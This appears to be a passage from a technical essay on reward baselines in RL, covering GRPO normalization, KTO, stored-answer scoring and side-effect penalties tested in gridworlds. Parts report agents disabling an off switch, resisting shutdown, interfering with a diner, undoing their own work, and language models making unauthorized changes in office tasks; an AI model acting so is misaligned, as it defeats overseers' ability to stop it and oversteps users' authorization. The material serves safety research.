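After subtracting the average, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike the factor of 7/8, this divisor differs between prompts. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). The prompt's gradient becomes

∇p / √( p(1 − p) ) = ∇[ 2 · arcsin √p ].

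GRPO with large groups therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) both derive this result. The weight on a prompt is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts slightly more than raising another's from 50% to 54%. The division thus gives as much extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves as to prompts it almost always fails.

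Davis and Recht show that other divisors lead to other objectives. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct responses and averages over them, in effect divides by the success rate. In large groups the weights are:

| Divisor | Objective for each prompt | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
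| Success rate | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance | log( p/(1 − p) ) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

All four objectives rise with p, so a model that can solve every prompt has the same optimum under each. Their results differ when improving on one prompt lowers success on another, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of the alternatives to the plain success rate, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

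Multiplying a prompt's reward gradient by a weight w has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's coefficient, β, by w. In large groups, GRPO therefore penalizes divergence on a prompt with a 1% success rate a fifth as strongly as on one with a 50% success rate.

Small groups weaken these effects. With eight responses per group, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives weights of 1.9 at p = 0.5 and 2.6 at p = 0.01. The weight can never exceed √(G − 1), because groups whose responses are all right or all wrong contribute no gradient. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of the division using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 math problems. In large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

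*DisCO* (2025) argues that a difficulty bias remains even without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The gradient still contains a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a prompt. But that factor is part of the gradient of the success rate itself, which is small when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong. It is a bias only if developers want something other than the highest average success rate, such as more effort on hard prompts.

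The division can also change the best response to a single prompt when chance affects the reward. Suppose a model forecasts an event whose true probability is 70%, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A group contains several forecasts close to some value f. If the event happens, higher forecasts score better by an amount proportional to 1 − f. If it doesn't, they score worse by an amount proportional to f. Without the division, the average push toward higher forecasts is proportional to 0.7 · (1 − f) − 0.3 · f = 0.7 − f, so training settles at the true probability of 70%.

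Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factors 1 − f and f, because the spread of scores is proportional to them too. The average push becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 whatever the forecast, so training drives the model toward certainty. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, proves that the division biases the training objective.

Rewards that depend on the group have a similar problem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that, with a diversity bonus and groups of four, the division lowers the probability at which one answer settles from 0.875 to 0.686. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ended training at 0.695.

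### Training without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues named the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts "difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. On math problems, their 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy, and its wrong answers became shorter. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, which probably explains the shorter answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) made the same two changes when training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Two runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a standard run. These differences are within the variation between runs.

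Larger experiments also found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. All three performed similarly. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, switching from the batch's standard deviation to the group's changed the estimated final pass rate by no more than the 0.02 margin of error. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference among the same three options.

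Small groups may be part of the reason. The scaling study sampled 16 responses per prompt, so no prompt could get more than about twice the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate. Its final recipe also dropped prompts the model already solved at least 90% of the time, which the division would have given more weight.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for keeping the division. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its success rate can curve as the parameters change. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on prompts with low variance, which is what the division does. On GSM8K, after 300 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division scored about 3 points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones than a model trained without it. The gap then narrowed,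 which suggests that the division mainly sped up training. The difference disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems.

Such comparisons are hard to make fair because leaving out the division also shrinks the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly threefold for groups of eight and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. But the division made every step at least twice as large, and each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so training on one couldn't affect the others. The result is therefore evidence that the division speeds up learning, but not that it improves the trade-off between prompts.

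Removing the division seriously harmed training that combined several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to zero. *GAGPO* (2026), which trains agents on tasks with many steps, reports that removing normalization hurt performance more than any other change it tested. The division changes the objective, but with a single right-or-wrong reward and small groups, in practice it seems mainly to affect the speed and stability of training.

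### KTO puts the reference point inside a curve

KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses that raters have labeled desirable or undesirable. It is based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people treat an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. In experiments with gambles, the median person valued a gain at (z − z₀)^0.88 and a loss at −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88.

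KTO replaces money with the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy, and replaces the power curve, which is numerically unstable in training, with the S-shaped function σ:

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z₀ = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

v = λ_D · σ( β · (r − z₀) ) for a desirable response

v = λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − r) ) for an undesirable one.

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U depending on the label. Both λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default, so standard KTO keeps the reference point and the curve but not the extra weight on losses.

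The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own responses. If training crudely makes every desirable response more likely, z₀ also rises and the value v barely improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in the current small batch with the next example's response, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Every example in the batch shares this estimate, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge is biased.

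Training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If v were a straight line, z₀ would drop out like any other baseline. On a curve, it determines how much each response counts, because the push on a response is proportional to the slope of the curve at r − z₀. Take a desirable response with r = 20 and β = 0.1:

| z₀ | Value v | Push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 42% |
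| 10 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.12 | 42% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 7% |

The response, its label and its probability are the same in every row. As the policy's other responses move away from the reference policy, this one goes from a clear gain to a clear loss, and training pushes it harder and then hardly at all. (Resetting the reference policy, as Trust Region KTO does, returns both r and z₀ to zero, where the push is strongest.)

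*PIPA* (2025) interprets z₀ as the log odds that a response to the prompt is undesirable. In the version with β = 1, a z₀ of 0 means even odds, and a z₀ of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 that the response is undesirable. Because z₀ grows as the policy moves further from its reference, KTO behaves as if good responses became rarer with that movement.

KTO updates the policy only weakly on responses whose r is far from z₀. If a response labeled desirable has a very low r, this helps when the label is wrong but hurts when the response is good and difficult to learn.

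In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, both parts of the design helped, but the curve mattered much more than the reference point, z₀. Removing z₀ lowered the score on GSM8K from 53.5 to 49.5 and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 49.0. Replacing the curve with a straight line, which makes z₀ irrelevant, lowered the scores to 42.0 and 6.1.

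### Scoring against a stored answer

Developers can also store a reference answer for each prompt and score new responses against it. The consequences depend on whether they reward matching the stored answer or beating it.

When a math problem has a known solution, training can reward the policy for matching the stored answer. That answer can't become too weak, because a policy that always matches it has nothing left to learn from that problem. Rewarding an essay for similarity to a stored answer, however, limits the policy to that answer's quality. Once the policy can write a better essay, it loses reward for doing so.

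If a judge measured how much better a response was than the stored answer, the stored answer's quality would be an ordinary baseline and would cancel. Usually the judge only picks a winner, and the win rate flattens as the policy pulls ahead. In GRPO, more and more groups then consist entirely of wins and contribute no gradient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with groups of eight equally good responses, the figures are:

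| Lead over the stored answer | Win rate | Groups with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

A stored answer that is far too strong causes the same problem, because every response loses.

The remaining signal also becomes less reliable. In a group with seven wins and one loss, dividing by the standard deviation gives each winner an advantage of 0.38 and the loser −2.65. If the judge picks the wrong winner 2% of the time and the policy should win more than 98% of the time, most losses are the judge's mistakes, so GRPO makes its largest updates mostly in response to those mistakes.

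Ethayarajh and colleagues evaluated models against stored answers that were about the right strength for comparing training methods. A version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO beat these answers 60.0% of the time, and one trained with KTO beat them 65.2% of the time. The same answers would be too weak to distinguish training methods for a much stronger model.

Developers can replace stored answers with better ones when too many groups contain only wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the replacement doesn't change which response to a prompt is best, but it does change how much each prompt counts and how large the reward is relative to a KL penalty. Win rates flatten as the policy pulls ahead of the stored answers, so a one-unit improvement earns only about a twentieth as much reward against a stored answer four units weaker as against an equally good one. The penalty doesn't shrink with the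 reward, so a policy that keeps training against outdated answers may drift back toward its reference policy.

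## Three baselines for measuring side effects

In research on side effects, the baseline is a state of the world instead of a number, and the agent loses reward for departing from it. A badly chosen baseline can make the agent take food from a diner or destroy something it has just saved.

### Charging for changes to the world

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain the problem with two examples. One agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. If reward depends only on speed and the finished omelette, both agents will break something they can't repair. The designer wants the vase left whole but doesn't mind about the eggs, because making an omelette requires breaking them.

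A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette no matter how much reward it earned. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty instead, so that at each step the agent receives

r − β · d( s ; s′ ).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. As with the KL penalty, β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Suppose breaking a vase or an egg incurs a penalty of 5 points after multiplying by β. The agent then scores higher if it avoids the vase by taking a detour that loses 2 points for time, and it still gains by breaking three eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

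This approach is meant for cases where nobody can list the unwanted changes in advance. An agent in a kitchen, for example, has no list of permitted changes, so its effects have to be compared with a baseline state instead. In office software, such a list is feasible. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change they made against the changes the user had authorized. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also included an unauthorized change, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counted any change made before asking a clarifying question as a violation. Excluding those requests, the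 figure was 4.1%.

### Three candidates for the baseline state

| Baseline | State used after t steps | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | Nothing |
| Inaction | The state that would have resulted had the agent never acted | The outside world |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its latest action | The outside world and the agent's own past actions |

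Suppose a household robot paints a door at 9:00, the mail arrives at 9:30, and the robot moves a chair at 10:00. Just after that move, the starting-state baseline has an unpainted door, no mail and the chair in its old place. The inaction baseline is the same except that the mail has arrived. The stepwise inaction baseline has the mail and the painted door, so it differs from the actual state only in the chair's position. Under this last baseline, the robot is penalized for the chair at 10:00 and was already penalized for the door at 9:00.

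*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces the stepwise baseline and points out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes events already under way will put it in good order. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to the agent's actions, so its latest state is the one to preserve.

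The stepwise baseline resembles the previous policy in PPO, which limits each update but not the total change across updates. The starting-state baseline is more like a fixed reference policy. The inaction baseline has no counterpart among the reference policies, because it changes over time without any influence from the agent.

Designers also have to decide what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues define it as a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In earlier work, Armstrong and Levinstein imagined that nobody had ever deployed the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that these two baselines can differ, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. They also warn that inaction isn't always safe. If an agent takes over a car that is already moving, the inaction baseline probably includes a crash.

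### How far apart are two states?

The deviation measure d needs a way to compare states. The simplest one asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Let N be the number of steps that the trip from state x to state y takes. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = the highest average of γ^N that any policy achieves,

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state four steps away has a reachability of 0.96. With γ = 1, which Krakovna and colleagues call undiscounted, any state that the agent can be sure of reaching eventually counts as 1. A state that the agent can never reach counts as 0 in both cases.

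Unreachability is then

d = 1 − R(s; s′).

This measure can't tell a small irreversible change from a large one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, asks instead how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states z of max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 ).

A room with two vases has four possible states: both whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. Compared with the intact room, breaking one vase puts two of the four states permanently out of reach, so undiscounted relative reachability is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach and raises the measure to 3/4. The unreachability measure is 1 in either case, so it adds no penalty for breaking the second vase.

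Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues use, replaces states with goals. It takes a set of auxiliary reward functions and compares V, the most reward that the agent could collect under each:

d = average over the reward functions of | V(s′) − V(s) |.

The max in relative reachability and the absolute value in attainable utility stop the baseline from canceling out of the objective. Suppose relative reachability were a plain average of R(s′; z) − R(s; z). The agent's actions don't affect s′ under the starting-state or inaction baseline, so R(s′; z) would cancel like a reward baseline. The agent would earn reward for keeping states within reach, whatever would have happened without it. The max prevents this by counting only losses, so the agent gains nothing by doing better than the baseline.

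### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, and its share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 and stayed at zero for the rest. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

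The researchers scored behavior with a performance function hidden from the agent, which gave 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the bad behavior that each world tests for. For every penalty in every world, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes. A failure here is more informative than a success, because this method shows each penalty at its best and a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score for choosing β.

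| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Good | Good |
| Vase | Unreachability and relative reachability, discounted | Good | Puts the vase back | Good |
| Vase | The same two, undiscounted, counting losses only | Good | Good | Good |
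| Box | Unreachability | Traps the box | Traps the box | Traps the box |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

### Interfering with a diner

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square toward a hungry diner after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

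With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored 0 because the agent removed the sushi. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Both penalties count this loss against the agent, although the diner caused it, and the agent can avoid them by keeping the sushi away from the diner, which is interference. All penalties with the other two baselines scored close to 1, since the diner eats the sushi in those baselines too.

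An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The routes are equally fast, so it had no reason to prefer either and usually left the dish alone. Even a very small penalty breaks such a tie. The experiment therefore shows which way the starting-state baseline pushes the agent, but not how much task reward the agent would give up to interfere.

With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed the interference test only because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 and can't influence the agent's choice. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on the results, says this avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

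*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy then does better from the initial state than the default course of action, such as doing nothing. In a world without chance events, neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline creates this incentive, because an agent that does nothing stays on the baseline and no policy can beat a penalty of zero. The starting-state baseline creates it whenever the world drifts away from its initial state and the agent can counteract the drift.

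The same paper also tests an agent with no baseline. The agent earned extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, much as it would under relative reachability if the baseline canceled out. It took the sushi in every episode, but never did so when given an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The rates of other side effects didn't change.

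### Saving a vase and putting it back

In the vase world, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. The designer wants the agent to save the vase and then stay put.

The inaction baseline penalizes saving the vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent loses 2 points on each step where the actual world differs from the baseline, and that it saves the vase on step 1. If it then stays put, it is penalized on all 20 steps and loses 40 points. If it puts the vase back on step 2 and the vase breaks on step 5, the two worlds match from then on, so it is penalized on only four steps and loses 8 points.

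Under the stepwise baseline, saving the vase differs from doing nothing on that step, so the agent loses 2 points once. The next step's baseline already includes the saved vase, so putting it back is a new deviation and the agent loses another 2 points.

| Behavior | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and stay put | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
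| Save the vase, then put it back | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Offsetting means undoing one's own work to reduce the penalty. Changing β can't prevent it here. If each deviating step is penalized c points, staying put after saving the vase scores 50 − 20c under the inaction baseline. Putting the vase back scores 50 − 4c, which is higher for every positive c. Once c exceeds 12.5, the agent stops saving the vase at all. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent saves the vase and keeps it safe whenever c is below 50.

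The experiments mostly support this. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0, worse than the 0.98 scored by an agent with no penalty. Every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline. They all did well with the starting-state baseline too, because the vase was intact at the start.

With the inaction baseline, whether the agent offset also depended on the deviation measure. It did not offset under undiscounted measures that count only losses. The agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so by these measures saving it loses nothing and there is no penalty to escape. With discounting, saving the vase puts the broken-vase state a few steps further away, which produces a small penalty on every step. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, it can improve its score only by reducing that penalty, so it offsets. Measures of absolute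 difference also led to offsetting, since a saved vase opens up new states and these measures count gains as deviations. Under discounted attainable utility that counted only losses, the agent sometimes did not offset, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that learning hadn't fully converged.

The formal test for interference doesn't detect offsetting because it applies only to the initial state. Under the inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty in that state, but it does once the agent has changed something. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty in any state the agent can reach, at least in a deterministic environment.

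Offsetting can do more harm when the change being undone is old. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that people may have made decisions that depend on something the agent did long ago, so reversing it could hurt them badly. But they don't consider all offsetting bad. If a robot opens the front door to fetch groceries, its owner wants it to close the door again. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the results of the task, which the agent should leave in place, from changes it made only along the way, which it should undo. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both kinds of change, while the stepwise baseline doesn't encourage it to undo either.

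Another remedy keeps the inaction baseline and changes the task reward. The designer could give 2.5 points for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points at once. Saving it and staying put would still earn 10 points in total, but putting it back on step 2 would now lose 5.5. Lindner and colleagues, who attribute this kind of remedy to Krakovna and colleagues, doubt that it works in general. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. A reward large enough to stop offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

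### A fault that no baseline can fix

In the box world, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never retrieve it. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move.

Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as with no penalty. Neither push is fully reversible. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original arrangement. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one because it loses less reward for moving. Relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in a corner rules out many more states and goals than a box that can still move.

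The starting-state and inaction baselines are identical in this world because nothing changes unless the agent acts. A designer who tested only in it might conclude that the choice of baseline doesn't matter.

### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues ran one more test, in which an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch. They left out the stepwise baseline because their code for it assumed a deterministic environment, and this one involved chance.

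With the starting-state baseline, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because that action is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the outcome depended on whether the measure counted gains. Staying on is a gain because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been shut down. When relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses, they did not penalize staying on, and the agent disabled the switch. When they counted absolute differences, it left the switch alone. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

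### The comparison by Turner and colleagues

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will make mistakes in the reward and want to correct them later. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in this ability. It divides the penalty by the total auxiliary reward that would remain available if the agent did nothing, so that the same penalty strength has roughly the same effect in different environments.

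The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions, though in one of the worlds as few as five were enough. An agent first learned over 6,000 episodes how much reward it could get under each. The comparison of baselines then used agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Each world had one side effect to avoid. In the last world, a pallet was moving toward a person, and the agent was supposed to let it arrive.

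| Penalty | Traps a crate | Bumps into a person | Disables the off switch | Puts the vase back | Stops the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the stepwise baseline with absolute differences avoided all five. The starting-state baseline again led to interference, and the inaction baseline led to offsetting. The two groups wrote their experiments separately, so their agreement is good evidence that these incentives come from the baselines rather than from a quirk of one program.

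Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues report different results for the off switch under the starting-state baseline. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, the starting-state agent left the switch alone only when the penalty strength was above 1, and the comparison used 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best penalty strength (β) for each penalty, which may explain why their agent behaved better. The stepwise agent needed its nine-step look-ahead to leave the switch alone. A version that compared only the next step disabled the switch, because shutdown comes later than the action that prevents it.

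In Turner and colleagues' tests, relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed on both the vase and the off switch. They expected it to do as well as their own measure if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues' results support this prediction for the vase, the box and interference, but include no stepwise result for the off switch.

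Both sets of worlds are tiny, and the researchers built or chose them to expose particular faults. The stepwise baseline did best on faults that its competitors were known to have, which is little evidence about its own faults. Later work has still adopted it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it so that its agent is penalized only once for each effect and not at all for standing still.

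### Comparing outcomes instead of states

An agent puts the vase back because the penalty counts a saved vase as a deviation like any other. Some recent work avoids this by comparing how good the results are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent does harm only if it leaves them below that value, so saving a vase can't count against it.

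Knocking one over counts, but it is hardly a catastrophe. To measure severity, Marklund and colleagues add a much lower reference value, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If the no-agent value is 100 and this lower value is 0, an agent that leaves people at 99 has undone 1% of what they had, and one that leaves them at 20 has undone 80%. The definition is a theoretical tool. To use it as a training penalty, a designer would need to know what people value in every state, and side-effect penalties are supposed to work without that knowledge.

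In medicine, the comparison can sometimes use a measured outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) scores each treatment as its outcome minus β times its harm rate, the probability that the patient would have done better under a reference treatment. As with the stepwise baseline, the comparison at each decision starts from the patient's current condition.

In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and harms nobody at the second decision. Switching to medication at that decision lowers the average outcome per patient by 0.25 points and the harm rate by 0.5, so surgery followed by medication has the higher penalized score whenever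 β is above 0.5.

No patient receives both treatments at once, so we can't calculate the harm rate from the data without assuming how the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Surgery then harms 24% of patients if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but 1.3% if their correlation is 0.9. Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

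## What a baseline that restarts at every step leaves out

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworlds because it restarts from the agent's current state at each step, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. But restarting also makes everything the agent has already done part of the baseline, including actions whose harm hasn't happened yet. When the harm occurs, it appears in both the actual state and the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

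### Delayed effects

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Suppose the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the agent puts it down, the vase is still intact, so the penalty covers only the move. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the stepwise baseline too, so it breaks there as well, and no step's penalty includes the breakage.

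Their repair is the inaction rollout. A simulator takes the actual state and the baseline state and runs both forward with the agent doing nothing. In the first simulation the vase breaks, and in the second it stays whole, so the agent pays for the breakage at the moment it puts the vase on the belt. The penalty compares an average over each simulated future:

RV(s₀) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s₀) + γ · V(s₁) + γ² · V(s₂) + … ]

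V is the quantity used in the deviation measure, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state. s_k is the state after k steps of inaction, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, a loss after two steps counts 98% as much as an immediate one, and a loss after 100 steps counts 37% as much. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two simulations at a single future step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step.

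Rollouts also assume that the agent never acts again, which can make an ordinary action look disastrous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps, where the simulation includes the jump but not the agent's preparations for landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Inaction is a poor default for an agent in the middle of a task that needs constant control. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car leaves the road and crashes. The baseline therefore includes a crash at every moment of the drive, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

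Rollouts make this worse. If the crash is five steps away, comparing only the next state would still show the spill. With rollouts, the two simulations differ for five steps and then both end in the same wreck. With γ = 0.99, those five steps carry about 5% of the total weight, so the penalty for the spill is a twentieth of what it would be in a parked car. Looking further ahead catches more delayed harm, but it also gives more weight to a disaster that the agent does not plan to cause.

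### Good and bad offsetting

Rollouts leave a gap even when inaction is harmless and the simulator is perfect. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of an agent that has to go to the store. To leave the house, the agent must open the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

Suppose that a broken vase carries a penalty of 10 points and that closing the door takes time worth 1 point. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break. From then on, the broken vase is the default. The agent loses nothing more by leaving the door open and would lose another point by closing it, so it leaves the door open. (If the measure penalizes gains as well as losses, the agent would lose a further 10 points for closing the door, because that saves the vase.)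 The inaction baseline compares the result with a house whose door never opened. If the penalty applies once, at the end, the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it.

Closing the door is good offsetting because it prevents harm that the agent set in motion, while putting a rescued vase back on the belt undoes the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both, so in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argues that designers face a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

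In a second example from the post, an agent accelerates a car, which then keeps moving by default toward a red light and a pedestrian. The objective penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking counts as a deviation.

Krakovna prefers the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward in every state where the task remains done. Where such a reward isn't feasible, she proposes a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline only when the agent earns a task reward. The agent that rescues the vase gets its reward at once, so the baseline now includes the safe vase, and putting it back incurs a penalty. The agent on its way to the store hasn't earned a reward when it opens the door, so the door is still closed in the baseline. The hybrid works only if rewards are rare and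 mark finished tasks.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said she had first concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, then changed her mind. She still had no good answer to what should replace it. An agent that builds a nuclear power plant should clean up the resulting pollution, but one that finds a cure for cancer shouldn't undo the longer lives that follow. Both are consequences of a completed task, and a baseline provides no way to tell which of them people want.

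Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal and let the agent undo everything else. That would handle the vase and the door. But the pollution follows from running the plant, so the rule would seem to protect the pollution too.

### What happens by default, and what should happen

In a comment on Krakovna's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should also take into account whether its baseline is desirable, since the baseline is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what ought not to. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen would take human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

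This reply fits the inaction baseline better than the stepwise one. If nobody had deployed the agent, the car would have stayed parked and the pedestrian would have lived. The collision becomes the default outcome only after the agent accelerates, so the stepwise baseline filters it out even though the agent caused it.

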